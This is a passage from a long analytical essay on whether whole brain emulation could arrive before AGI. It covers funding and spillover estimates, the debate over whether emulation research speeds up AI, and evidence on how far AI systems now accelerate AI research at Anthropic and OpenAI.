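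Small fields are cheap to speed up. In Jones's model, the speed of research is proportional to E^λ, where E is research effort, so doubling the effort speeds up any two fields with the same λ by the same percentage. Doubling the effort on emulation might cost $30 million a year, while doubling it in AI would cost hundreds of billions. With λ = 0.5, raising emulation's budget from $30 million to $1 billion a year would make its research almost six times as fast.

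That calculation assumes that money turns into research immediately. According to the post, setting up laboratories and training staff takes years, so the money would have almost no useful effect if AGI is less than five years away. The part of the problem that most needs researchers, the rules by which synapses change, has almost none to build on. A survey of participants at Rao's workshop listed lack of expertise and lack of guiding paradigms, as well as lack of funding, as possible barriers to emulation research.

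The existing forecasts already depend on much of this money. Schons thinks researchers could produce an accurate emulation of an animal with fewer than a million neurons, such as a fruit fly, in three to eight years for about $100 million. If that succeeds, his optimistic estimate is $1 billion for a mouse in the 2030s and tens of billions for a human by the late 2040s, though the human date could slip by another 20 to 50 years. At $30 million a year, a $30 billion project would take a thousand years, so the late-2040s date depends on the field getting far more money than it has now, and donors would have to give even more to beat it.

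Part of the argument still holds. Tens of billions of dollars is less than the world spends on AI in a year, and a single rich donor could fund the early steps. An emulated fly would show which details matter, which is what researchers most need to know. Money could therefore bring forward the date of emulation by many years if AGI is decades away, but probably not if AGI is five years away.

### If AI stalls

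Koene's argument starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher who expected AGI to come soon. Aschenbrenner measured progress in effective compute, the amount of computing power combined with how efficiently AI software uses it. He expected it to grow by more than ten orders of magnitude during the 2020s, whereas Moore's law, the long-run trend in chips, gave only 1 to 1.5 per decade. But much of the growth comes from steps that companies can take only once, such as raising spending from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, designing chips specifically for AI and hiring most of the available talent. After the early 2030s, progress would be several times slower.

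Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI would probably arrive before the slowdown. Koene considers what happens if it does not. Once a computing cluster costs between $100 billion and $1 trillion, building a larger one may cost more than hiring people to do the work. Further progress might then depend on insights from the brain, especially into how its regions combine different algorithms.

But emulation can come first only if the slowdown is early and severe. Suppose AGI needs five more years at today's pace. If the pace falls to a quarter of that tomorrow, AGI takes 20 years and arrives around Schons's optimistic date for a human emulation. If the pace falls only after three years, the remaining two years of work take eight, and AGI arrives in 11 years. Koene wrote in 2024 that the outcome would be apparent within a few years, and by late 2026 AI progress had not slowed.

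Whether a stall in AI would let emulation come first also depends on the cause of the stall. A shortage of chips would hurt emulation as well, since emulating one person might take 20,000 of them. A shortage of training data would leave emulation mostly unharmed, though the AI tools it uses would stop improving. If AI stalls for lack of ideas, as Koene supposes, emulation research could supply them and end the stall before anyone builds an emulation.

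### Neuroscience's own tools

Neuroscientists have also improved their instruments for decades, without waiting for AI. Schons writes that in the 1980s electrodes could record perhaps five neurons at once, about 200 times per second. Optical methods can now record a million neurons in a mouse about 20 times per second. That is a rise from 1,000 measurements per second to 20 million. Schons gives a more conservative estimate of a thousandfold increase over 40 years, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025 at a glance* (2025) similarly reports roughly fivefold growth per decade since the 1980s. Progress has been faster lately, with Zanichelli and colleagues finding an increase of about a hundredfold since 2008.

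The table shows how long it would take, at each of these rates, to go from 20 million measurements per second to measuring every neuron in a brain 200 times per second.

| Brain | Measurements needed per second | At fivefold per decade | At the pace since 2008 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | 14 billion | 41 years | 24 years |
| Human | 17 trillion | 85 years | 50 years |

Even these numbers are generous, because light does not penetrate far into brain tissue and faster cameras would not change that. Schons's guide suggests that recording a whole mouse brain may not be possible until late this century, if ever. Researchers who want a human emulation sooner will have to infer much of the activity from the structure and chemistry of dead tissue, which nobody yet knows how to do reliably.

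Mapping costs have fallen too. The 1986 worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron, and recent maps of small animals cost about $100 per neuron. Costs changed little for a long time, until faster computers and better image recognition made automatic tracing practical in the 2010s. Mouse neurons are larger and more complicated, and correcting the tracing of one still costs about $1,000. To map a human brain for $1 billion, the full cost would have to fall to about one cent per neuron.

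These trends are impressive, but steady exponential growth is not evidence of the kind of feedback loop people expect in AI. Fivefold growth per decade means that capacity doubles at a constant rate, about every 4.3 years. In a loop with positive g, each doubling comes sooner than the one before. Steady growth can also continue without any loop, as long as people outside the field keep supplying better inputs. Much of the progress in mapping came from chips and image recognition that engineers developed for other purposes.

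Neuroscientists produced some of the improvement themselves, including better fluorescent sensors and expansion microscopy. Their tools are cumulative in that each new method builds on earlier ones, but people still have to invent the next one. A one-time switch from electrodes to optical methods could explain the faster growth since 2008 without a feedback loop, in which case growth would level off.

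The best candidate for a real feedback loop is what Patrick Mineault called virtual neuroscience at the 2024 workshop. As Rao summarizes it, researchers would train AI models on recordings from many animals and then experiment on the models. They could observe every part of a virtual brain, switch off any neuron and repeat the test exactly, without surgery. Mineault estimated that about a million hours of neural recordings might be nearly enough to train such models. If it works, each batch of recordings would improve the models, and better models would replace some slow experiments. But a model trained on a few hours of activity cannot reveal how synapses change over weeks if the recordings contain no trace of it, so the hardest measurements could still have to be made in the laboratory.

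### The loop that starts at the finish

A working human emulation would give neuroscience the copyable workforce it lacks. Emulated neuroscientists could improve the scanning method or find a cheaper way to run the model, which would make it possible to run more of them. At the 2023 workshop, the economist Robin Hanson described an economy in which most emulations are copies of the most productive people and run much faster than humans.

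On current estimates the loop would start slowly. At five times normal speed, 100 emulations could do the work of the 500 people who now work on the problem. Running them would take about 2 million high-end AI chips and cost around $4 million an hour. That is 5 percent of the 40 million chips that *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* projects will exist at the end of 2026. The emulations would still have to wait for laboratory work, because neurons grown for experiments take one to three months to mature. And if the first emulation is a generic brain with fixed synapses, it will have no training in neuroscience and be unable to learn any, so the loop would have to wait for a better emulation that can learn.

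All of this comes too late to help emulation arrive before AGI. If emulation does come first, emulations might help align AI and give humans an advantage over AGI, as Foresight Institute's record suggests. But emulated researchers could work on AI as easily as on neuroscience, and AI companies would have strong reasons to hire them. Emulation's lead could therefore make AGI safer or only hasten it, depending on who employed the emulated researchers.

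## The case that emulation research speeds up AI

Emulation research could speed up AI long before AI companies could hire emulated researchers. Some critics of emulation think ψ, the spillover from neuroscience to AI, is well above zero, or would grow if emulation research went well. If they are right, neuroscience does produce feedback, but AI developers get most of the benefit.

### Brain-inspired AI as a by-product

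In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom warned that people trying to emulate brains might produce brain-inspired AI first, which would use some of the brain's algorithms without copying any particular person. He thought this kind of AI might be the least safe form of machine intelligence.

In a 2017 paper, Daniel Eth compared three routes to human-level AI: emulation, brain-inspired AI, and AI designed without reference to the brain. He argued that a brain-inspired system would be messier than one designed without reference to the brain, and so harder to give particular values. Unlike an emulation, it would also lack human safeguards such as compassion. Eth wanted emulation to come first, partly because fast-thinking emulated people could manage the later move to more powerful AI more safely than biological people could.

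Eth therefore looked for technologies that would favour emulation over brain-inspired AI, and proposed nanoscale neural probes, which are small enough to measure activity inside neurons. Much of the brain's information processing happens at that scale, so Eth thought emulation was unlikely to succeed without such probes.

Better scanning might favour emulation in the same way. Evolution fitted the brain's wiring to the behaviour of biological neurons, so a wiring map may be of little use to engineers whose artificial neurons behave differently. Accurate models of neurons would remove that obstacle. On this reasoning, people who want emulation without brain-inspired AI should fund microscopes before neuron models.

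But AI developers might not need to copy the wiring. They could train an artificial network to reproduce recorded brain activity, much as they train language models to reproduce text. With data from many brains, the network might learn useful ways of representing the world and learning about it, even if no single brain's data were complete. It would not be a copy of anyone, so it would lack the safety that people hope to get by copying somebody they trust. Scanning teams will probably spend decades collecting such data before they have scanned a whole human brain, and someone would very likely train AI on it in the meantime.

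### Partial brain emulations

The 2026 essay *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* generalizes this worry into an argument about partial brain emulations. It uses the term for models that capture only some of what makes brains capable, and for the methods of building them. A partial emulation need not speak or think. Even an accurate long-term model of a single neuron would count, because it would include the rules by which the neuron changes as it learns.

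An emulation has to get many things right, and some are much easier than others. Small brains are easier to scan than large ones, common cell types are easier to study than rare ones, and electrical signals lasting milliseconds are easier to measure than changes in gene activity over days. Researchers will tend to solve the easy parts first, and to solve each part roughly before solving it accurately. It is possible but unlikely that a project would learn almost nothing about the brain for 95 percent of its duration and then learn everything at once.

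For a long period, computers could then run some of the brain's algorithms but not emulate a whole person. AI developers would be well placed to use those algorithms, since they already look for uses for pieces of intelligence. Their task would also be easier than the emulation team's, because they could replace the missing parts with anything that worked.

If a project emulated a mouse as a harmless test, for example, somebody else could take the simulated cortex, make it many times larger and train it on tasks that mice never face. The enlarged version might be dangerous. A project that moved on to monkeys and chimpanzees would give developers better starting material at each step.

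The essay compares this with the history of AI safety research. Researchers who worked publicly on how advanced AI might function produced ideas that helped others build it. Neither they nor the researchers who avoided such ideas learned how to make it safe.

A simple calculation shows what the conclusion depends on. Let B be the benefit of a whole emulation and C the harm that a partial one does by bringing AGI forward. Let q be the chance that a project gets as far as a useful partial emulation, and p the chance that it completes a whole one in time to matter. The expected value of the project is

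pB − qC

which is positive only if p/q is greater than C/B. If the harm is a tenth as large as the benefit, a project that reaches the partial stage needs more than a one-in-ten chance of finishing. The essay's conclusion requires p/q to be small compared with C/B. Existing forecasts make a small p/q plausible, since they put human emulation decades away. The size of C is much less certain, because it depends on how much sooner AGI would arrive.

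### Can a project skip the partial stage?

A secret project might keep its partial results from AI developers, but emulation would take a large team many years, and people who change jobs can take what they know with them. Even the news that a method works can be enough for others to reproduce it.

Sandberg and Bostrom's hypothesis suggests another way emulation research might avoid speeding up AI. If a team can copy a brain without understanding it, perhaps it will have no algorithms to reveal. The essay argues that a team probably couldn't work this way in practice. It would have to test models of single neurons and run small emulations to find its mistakes. Most proposals for making emulation feasible also involve simplifying the brain, which takes some understanding. And a team that can copy a whole brain can also copy a piece of cortex, and could probably have done so much earlier.

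Byrnes, who wrote *Connectomics seems great from an AI x-risk perspective*, also thinks that copying without understanding is impractical. He makes the comparison with computer chips. Even the fastest modern computer, he says, cannot simulate the individual transistors of the 1972 video game Pong in real time, so anyone who wants to run Pong on a new machine has to know what the circuit computes and reproduce that.

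A team could also emulate only the brain's fast electrical activity, without the rules by which synapses change. This would keep developers from getting the learning algorithm, but the emulated person might behave normally for only a second or half a minute. According to the essay, such an emulation would be about as useful as a language model, which people already have.

Machine learning could fill some of the gaps by adjusting the unknown parts of a model until the whole performs well. But measuring whether a system is useful is much easier than measuring whether it works the way a human does, so each gap filled this way could make the model more capable without making it more like the person being emulated. The team would also have shown AI developers how to turn a partial emulation into a working system.

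One commenter on the essay objects that AI companies are progressing rapidly without this help. The commenter argues that if governments ban AGI research, nobody can use the partial emulations, and if they do not, the companies will build AGI anyway. The author replies that no ban would stop all AGI research, because small-scale work on new algorithms is hard to police. A permitted emulation programme would keep producing such algorithms. Without a ban, people who want emulations to protect them from AI must assume that an emulated person could do something the AI systems of the time could not. Some of that ability would exist in a computer before the emulation was complete.

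This is a good reply to people who want emulations for their intelligence. It is weaker against people who want emulations for their character, because an emulation could be less capable than the best AI systems and still be useful as a supervisor that humans trust.

### Innate drives and the cortex

Steven Byrnes accepts much of this argument. He would guess, without much confidence, that planned emulation research was harmful if he knew no details about it. He defends connectomics as an exception, especially for the parts of the brain that set innate drives.

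Byrnes divides the brain into the cortex, thalamus, striatum and cerebellum, which run large learning algorithms, and the hypothalamus and brainstem, which do other things, including producing hunger, fear and the social instincts. In machine learning terms, the hypothalamus and brainstem calculate the rewards that train the learning algorithms. An AI developer who copied only the learning algorithms would have a powerful learner without knowing how to make it care about people. Byrnes would therefore like researchers to understand the drives first and the learning algorithms much later, but most neuroscientists with a talent for algorithms are working in the opposite order.

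On his account, a complete wiring map would help much more with the drives. The cortex repeats roughly the same structure throughout, so researchers can learn about its algorithm from small samples. They already have tens of thousands of papers on the mouse cortex and a dense map of a cubic millimetre of it. A larger map would show more of what a particular animal had learned, but little about how learning works.

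The hypothalamus and brainstem contain perhaps a few thousand distinct groups of neurons, each with its own function, such as tracking loneliness. Byrnes estimates that researchers carefully characterize about ten of these groups a year. At that rate, 3,000 groups would take 300 years. A connectome could show which groups deserve closer study, though it would not explain what each one does.

Byrnes also argues that developers have little reason to study human drives because they don't need to understand them to build AGI. The cortex's algorithm may be worked out whatever safety researchers do, but we may not understand compassion in time unless someone funds the research. Others share his interest in drives. *What AI can learn from hunger*, an essay listed on The Transmitter's *NeuroAI* page, recommends the brain as a model for AI safety because a small set of wants keeps lasting control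 over a much larger cognitive system.

The net-harm essay counters that other researchers have promised large gains in safety for a slight acceleration of AI, and the results have been bad. It adds that funders could not tell the good projects from the bad ones, so they should put their money elsewhere, even though some projects may be worthwhile. Byrnes answers that past failures are a reason to examine each proposal sceptically, and that refusing to examine any of them is an overreaction.

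The author also thinks that research which stays away from the core of intelligence is safe partly because it will not solve the problem. In this view, understanding what a very intelligent mind would value requires understanding how its values hold up as it changes itself, which a map of the hypothalamus would not show. A whole-brain map would include the cortex, where human tissue might differ from mouse tissue in ways that give developers new ideas. The author is unsure how large this risk is and expects to defer to Byrnes on much of it.

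Much of the remaining disagreement is about when AGI will arrive and how long it could be delayed. The author believes AGI is more likely than not over 20 years away, and that norms and treaties could delay it considerably. By the author's admittedly rough numbers, an extra 0.1 percent chance of learning to align AI within a decade would not be worth shortening a 30-year pause to 28 years. Byrnes thinks AGI will probably arrive within 20 years and that a long worldwide halt is very unlikely, so he would accept slightly faster AI progress in exchange for useful safety research.

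Byrnes seems right that maps of the brain's wiring alone would give AI developers little. If wiring revealed the cortex's learning algorithm, the existing studies should already have revealed much of it. But mapping, the safest half of emulation research to pursue, cannot produce an emulation by itself. The other half, functionalization, requires the rules by which synapses change, and those rules are a large part of the learning algorithm that Byrnes hopes people will discover late.

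Byrnes expects brain-inspired AGI to come before emulation because anyone who understood the brain well enough to run a scanned one could build a brain-like AI without scanning anybody. If complete human connectomes already existed by then, emulation might arrive almost as soon, but it would still need more work, such as recovering memories that the wiring does not record.

### What neuroscience has contributed to AI so far

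Neuroscience once influenced computing directly. As The Transmitter recounts, John von Neumann's 1945 design for the EDVAC, an early computer, included a chapter on whether the machine was enough like a brain. The only work it cited was a 1943 paper on neural networks by Warren McCulloch and Walter Pitts.

To estimate the influence since then, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* sorts 20 advances in deep learning by how much they owe to neuroscience. Nearly all current AI depends on deep learning, which uses artificial neural networks with many layers.

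| Influence of neuroscience | Advances |
|---|---|
| Strong: a direct cause | Neural networks (1958), convolutional networks (1989) |
| Weak: a connection, but engineers could plausibly have got there alone | Temporal-difference learning (1988), recurrent networks (1990), experience replay (1992), rectified linear units (2011), attention (2014) |
| None | Training methods: backpropagation (1986), dropout (2012), the Adam optimizer (2014), batch normalization (2015), reinforcement learning from human feedback (2022). Network designs: LSTMs (1997), residual connections (2015), transformers (2017), mixture of experts (2017). Others: word embeddings (2013), generative adversarial networks (2014), diffusion models (2020), scaling laws (2020) |

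The post puts neuroscience's contribution at a generous 20 percent over the whole history, about 5 percent over the past 15 years, and a negligible amount over the past five. Counting each weak influence as a third of a strong one gives similar results, with 18 percent for the whole list and 5 percent for the advances since 2011. Both the weighting and the choice of advances are arbitrary. Neuroscience would get far more credit if neural networks were treated as the foundation of everything after them, but that would not show that new neuroscience still helps.

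Even some of the weak influences are doubtful. Richard Sutton drew on behavioural psychology and mathematics to develop temporal-difference learning, a method by which a system learns from errors in its own predictions. Nearly a decade later, in 1997, neuroscientists reported that dopamine neurons send signals resembling those errors. Sutton's idea helped them interpret the brain, so in this case AI influenced neuroscience.

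Citations between neuroscience and AI show a similar pattern. Renato Duarte of the University of Coimbra analyses them in *Examining the bridge between neuroscience and AI* (The Transmitter, 2026) and finds that the connection is real and growing but narrow. AI mostly supplies neuroscience with tools, and much of what it takes from neuroscience is classical concepts. Duarte concludes that AI's recent achievements work in ways that owe surprisingly little to neuroscience.

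According to two replies in The Transmitter, neuroscience has had more influence than this suggests. The first reply's objection is that citation graphs can miss ideas people brought with them when they moved between the fields. According to the second, the absolute number of brain-inspired AI papers is rising, and many design choices in current AI tools parallel supposed properties of the brain.

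Citation data miss some of neuroscience's influence on AI, because an engineer who trained in neuroscience may use an idea for years without citing its source. David Sussillo, a computational neuroscientist interviewed in The Transmitter's *Neuroscience gave AI its start. What happens now?* (2026), spent almost two decades at Google Brain and Meta Reality Labs. But counting people could exaggerate the influence, because a neuroscientist who joins an AI company brings mathematics and programming as well as knowledge of the brain. Emulation research would add to the influence that people carry into AI mainly by training more of them.

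The other reply is less convincing. The number of brain-inspired papers can rise while their share of AI research falls, and an AI method can resemble the brain without having come from studying it, as temporal-difference learning shows.

None of this rules out a large contribution later. The caption to the Sussillo interview suggests that AI may help neuroscience in the short term, while neuroscience may still reveal secrets for AI in the long term. The net-harm essay accepts that AI has gained little from neuroscience so far, but argues that this is because neuroscience is difficult and researchers have not yet learned much from the brain that AI developers could use.

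### How much sooner would AGI arrive?

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* uses its tally to estimate how investing $100 million in emulation research would affect AI progress. The estimate appears in an appendix written largely by Claude, Anthropic's AI model. It multiplies neuroscience's contribution to AI progress by the investment's share of a year's spending on neuroscience that might be relevant to AI.

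The number of years until AGI does not matter, because it cancels out. If AGI is twice as far away, neuroscience has twice as long to contribute, but the same $100 million is half as large a share of what neuroscientists spend over the period. The product is therefore the total acceleration in years:

| | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience's contribution to AI progress | 1% | 3% | 10% |
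| $100 million as a share of one year's relevant neuroscience | 5% | 7% | 10% |
| Product, as a fraction of a year | 0.05% | 0.21% | 1% |
| AGI arrives earlier by | 0.2 days | 0.8 days | 4 days |

In the central case, 0.03 × 0.07 = 0.0021 years, which is about 18 hours.

The 3 percent is a guess, based on the tally and a comparison of budgets. According to the post, relevant neuroscience receives at most about 2 percent as much funding as AI research and development, and if it contributed far more than that, AI companies would be making a huge mistake by not investing tens of billions in it. The comparison is weak evidence, because neuroscientists publish their findings and AI companies can use them for free. The 3 percent is an average over possibilities, and the post's single most likely figure is zero.

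The second row also depends on uncertain numbers. It assumes that relevant neuroscience costs $1 billion to $2 billion a year, but the post's budget comparison uses $2 billion to $4 billion, and another passage puts all basic neuroscience at $0.5 billion. With the 3 percent unchanged, these estimates give answers from about a quarter of a day to just over two days, so the effect of $100 million would be very small even if the budget figure were far off.

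The 10 percent average in the high case could come from a small chance of a large effect. The post considers the possibility that AI stalls because researchers have missed something fundamental, and that neuroscience is the quickest way to find it. If each decade had a 20 percent chance of a discovery that saved AI researchers five years, the average gain would be one year per decade, or 10 percent, even though neuroscience would do nothing for AI in most decades.

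The most questionable assumption is that a dollar spent on emulation helps AI only as much as the average dollar spent on relevant neuroscience. This may be reasonable for an early grant that pays for microscopes. But the net-harm essay is about a project that comes close to succeeding, and such a project would spend far more than the average laboratory and learn far more about how brains work.

A $30 billion human emulation project is 300 times as large as a $100 million grant. If the effect grows in proportion to spending, the project brings AGI forward by about seven and a half months in the central case, or about two years if neuroscience contributes 10 percent of AI progress instead of 3. This rough estimate suggests that a small grant can be almost harmless even though a programme large enough to produce a human emulation is not. The effect could be larger if the last discoveries before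 a whole emulation are the most useful to AI developers, or close to zero if AGI arrives before anyone makes them.

### Flourish

Flourish, a company founded in 2025 by former Amazon executive Rob Williams and neuroscientist Thomas Reardon, is testing whether neuroscience can produce better AI. It reportedly raised $500 million at a valuation of $2.5 billion, with about a fifth of the money coming from Amazon founder Jeff Bezos (SiliconANGLE, *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos*, 2026).

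Flourish plans to run its own neuroscience laboratory, with electron microscopes, and to study cortical columns, groups of neurons that may play a key role in how the cortex processes information. One of its neuroscientists described the aim as finding the brain's core algorithm. The company estimates that a server-grade graphics card uses about 30 times as much energy as a brain to process information, and hopes to cut AI's power use by more than a factor of ten. It reportedly expects a breakthrough within five years. Before then, it wants to offer a model for consumer devices that keeps learning as people use it.

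Current brain models lack continuous learning, so Flourish is looking for much the same knowledge that functionalization requires. Flourish also has more than ten times the money that emulation research receives in a year. If any team works out how synapses change, at least one well-funded company will be ready to use the answer.

The post's central estimate is that $500 million of average neuroscience would bring AGI forward by about four days. Flourish's backers presumably hope its research will do more than that, though they could profit from cheaper computation even if AGI came no sooner. Half a billion dollars is less than 1 percent of what the AI industry spends on research and development in a year, so most of the industry's research money is still going to other methods.

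If Flourish releases a competitive model by 2031, the source of its main ideas will matter most. A design that engineers could trace to measurements in the company's own laboratory would be strong evidence that ψ is well above zero. A model that succeeded because of ordinary machine learning would provide very little evidence, even if the company advertised it as brain-inspired. If Flourish fails, that would be evidence against a large spillover from the neuroscience of the next few years, but one laboratory could easily miss a discovery that a larger programme would make.

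Success would also weaken the case against emulation research. According to the net-harm essay, if Flourish or somebody else had already found the brain's dangerous algorithms but not yet built an AGI with them, an emulation project would have little left to reveal. Rushing to complete a human emulation might then make sense, although there could be very little time to do it.

### What a small return spillover does to the race

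If doubling neuroscientific knowledge made AI research 3 percent faster, ψ would be about 0.04. That is far below the 0.25 needed in the earlier example for neuroscience to make AI's growth accelerate. The asymmetry would remain almost unchanged, with a strong spillover from AI to neuroscience and only a weak one in the other direction.

Even a weak spillover from neuroscience to AI works against emulation arriving first. Each useful finding in neuroscience adds to AI's feedback loop, while neuroscientists benefit only later, through slightly better AI tools that AI developers can also use. This hardly matters if AGI is five years away and emulation is thirty, because AGI would arrive first anyway.

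Any speed-up to AI matters more in a close race. Suppose that AGI is 20 years away and that a $30 billion programme could complete a human emulation in 19 and a half years, six months before AGI. If the programme's discoveries bring AGI forward by seven and a half months, AGI would instead arrive about six weeks before the emulation.

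## Is AI research speeding itself up?

How soon AGI arrives depends partly on whether AI research has a strong feedback loop, as the asymmetry requires. The evidence is easy to misread because AI can do much of the research without making it much faster, and even if AI does speed it up, research may not keep accelerating.

### How much of the research AI does

AI systems now write most of the code at the companies that build them. At Anthropic, AI's share of approved code rose from a few percent in January 2025 to over 80 percent in May 2026, according to figures that Chan and colleagues collect. The company also estimates that AI systems completed 26 percent of its research and development with only high-level human supervision in August 2026, up from 1 percent in March.

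OpenAI has described its own position less precisely. In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, the company says that practically every part of it uses AI assistance, and that AI agents help to train, evaluate and secure future models. Chan and colleagues also cite a longer OpenAI account from September 2026, *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI*, among their evidence that the best systems now complete AI research tasks that take experts hours to days, up from tasks lasting seconds in 2023. But OpenAI's documentation for GPT-6, from the same month, lists research debugging tasks that the model fails and experienced researchers can complete.

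Forecasts of when AI will do nearly all AI research differ by years. The length of the tasks that AI systems can complete has doubled about every three months since 2024. Chan and colleagues calculate that if this continues, AI systems will be able to carry out months-long research projects by mid-2028. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Anthropic comes close to full automation by the end of 2027. RSI is recursive self-improvement, or AI that builds better AI. A simple model by Thomas Kwa puts 99 percent automation around 2032. It appears in *Notes*, a series of informal research updates from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems.

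### Why a share of the code is not a speed

AI can write most of the code for research without speeding up the research very much. Suppose researchers used to spend 30 percent of their time writing code, and AI now writes 80 percent of that code instantly. They save 24 percent of their time, so they finish the same work about 1.3 times as fast. If AI wrote all of the code, they would still work only about 1.4 times as fast, because choosing experiments, waiting for them to finish and interpreting the results would take as long as before.

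Some of the extra code may also be worth little. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but warned that the figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. In March, METR found that open-source maintainers would reject roughly half of the AI-written changes that pass a standard benchmark's automatic tests.

Kwa argues that the eightfold increase in code nevertheless implies, under standard economic assumptions, that coding agents alone make Anthropic's researchers more than twice as productive. This estimate depends heavily on how much additional code raises research output. Eight times as much code doubles output if output rises with the cube root of the amount of code, but increases it by about 41 percent if output rises with the sixth root.

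Anthropic's 26 percent figure is more informative because it covers research work in general. If AI does 26 percent of the work and people do as much as before, the total is about 1.35 times what people would produce alone. This assumes that the AI's part is as valuable as the rest, and it leaves out the help AI gives people with their own part. The 1.35 also measures research effort, so progress speeds up by less than that if λ, the exponent that measures how much extra effort helps, is below 1.

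Surveying researchers has not worked well either. Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied partly on a staff survey. METR (2026) reviewed the report and concluded that the survey provided little evidence because of its sample size, coarse questions and framing. Earlier METR research had found that people struggle to answer such questions accurately.

### Anthropic's pace since late 2025

One can avoid these problems by measuring how fast the models improve, and then asking how much of any change in that rate is due to AI. The most thorough attempt is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Over eleven weeks, METR's staff had access to internal data on training, staffing and unreleased models, and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as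 fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Other analyses of the same data give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. With models from all developers included, the figure is 1.4.

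*AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute does not explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributes about 80 percent of the acceleration to AI assistance. Anthropic moves at 1.9 times its old pace with that assistance and, on the simplest reading, would move at about 1.2 times without it. AI's speed multiplier there would then be about 1.6.

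Anthropic's own estimates are similar. In a report published in August, the company said that AI had sped up its research significantly, but by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version gave a central estimate of just under two, which the company thought was more likely too high than too low, though it considered a figure above two plausible. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private version. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's mid-July models may already have crossed its early warning threshold for automated research.

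These numbers surprised some specialists. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. This may be partly because outsiders see only the released models, and one unusually large step could explain their scores. Including the internal models' scores makes a sustained change of pace much harder to dismiss.

A sustained change of pace could still have another cause. In a late 2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running LessWrong thread, nostalgebraist (2024) compares Anthropic with OpenAI. OpenAI's rate of improvement on the index roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which it trained through trial and error to work through problems step by step. Nobody attributed this to coding agents, which were not yet good enough. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but roughly doubled in late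 2025. nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have got the same benefit from the same kind of training a year later.

Epoch AI, the research group behind the original index, finds that the 2024 acceleration coincided with heavier use of this training and with more computing power spent on each answer. One of the four measures it examined, a coding test that allows only five attempts and no outside tools, did not accelerate. Developers had not been training models for those conditions. This is some evidence that an index can rise faster partly because companies train their models on the kinds of task it contains.

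METR partly agrees, since it thinks causes other than AI assistance probably contributed to the acceleration in late 2025. The lower figure of 1.4 for all developers also fits nostalgebraist's account, although METR offers other explanations, including that Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than its rivals do. Outsiders cannot settle the question because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's staff saw that evidence and still attributed most of the current acceleration to AI. Their judgment deserves some weight, but the public data would look much the same if AI assistance had contributed little.

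### OpenAI's pretraining loss

The most dramatic figure comes from OpenAI's pretraining, the stage in which a language model learns to predict text. Loss measures how badly the model predicts. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, November 2026) reports the loss of 13 OpenAI models on a fixed sample of the company's own code, which it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the data. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since, seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, would suggest a slowdown.

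OpenAI's research has not become seven times as fast. The sevenfold figure comes from a comparison with a period when pretraining made almost no progress. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came almost three years later. OpenAI's models improved a great deal in those years, but nearly all of the improvement came from later stages of training.

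gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, another LessWrong thread, offers an explanation that needs no help from AI. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for about two years. Its president, Greg Brockman, described the model that appeared around March 2026, when the slope changes, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, OpenAI fixed its pretraining problems, applied a backlog of ideas that people had already worked out, and then used computing power that it had been unable to use well before.

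Going by the published slopes, loss fell by an average of roughly 0.05 a year over the four years from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2. That is twice the earlier rate and a third of the recent one. If the recent models mostly contain delayed work, this average is a better guide to the speed of research than either slope.

The measurements may also contain errors. Ord worries that the shape of the curve is an artefact, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small. OpenAI also changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o in 2024, which can change the loss per token. This cannot have caused a break in 2026, but it could have made the earlier progress look slower than it was.

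Kaplan (2026) responded in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* with a loss curve for Anthropic's models, which also falls over time. He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. But it leaves out reinforcement learning, the later training that teaches models skills such as solving scientific problems and writing code. A company could therefore make fast progress while its loss stayed flat, as OpenAI did, or lower its loss without an equal gain in useful ability.

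A lower loss can also come from better data, not only from better model designs. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models on every combination of each year's public training recipe and each year's public data from 2019 to 2025. Better data had made training 12 times as efficient, and better recipes had made it 3.7 times as efficient. Gains from data are part of the feedback loop if AI systems select and write the data, but mostly not if companies buy it with investors' money.

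### Can AI systems make discoveries?

In a statement quoted by Chan and colleagues, Google says that AI plays some part in almost all of its work on coding, technical design and research ideas, though how much varies by task. This describes how widely Google's staff use AI, but not how good the resulting ideas are.

There is some evidence that AI systems can produce useful ideas. Chan and colleagues describe an early automated pipeline that generated research ideas, ran experiments and wrote a paper. The paper passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though such workshops can have somewhat lower standards than the main conference.

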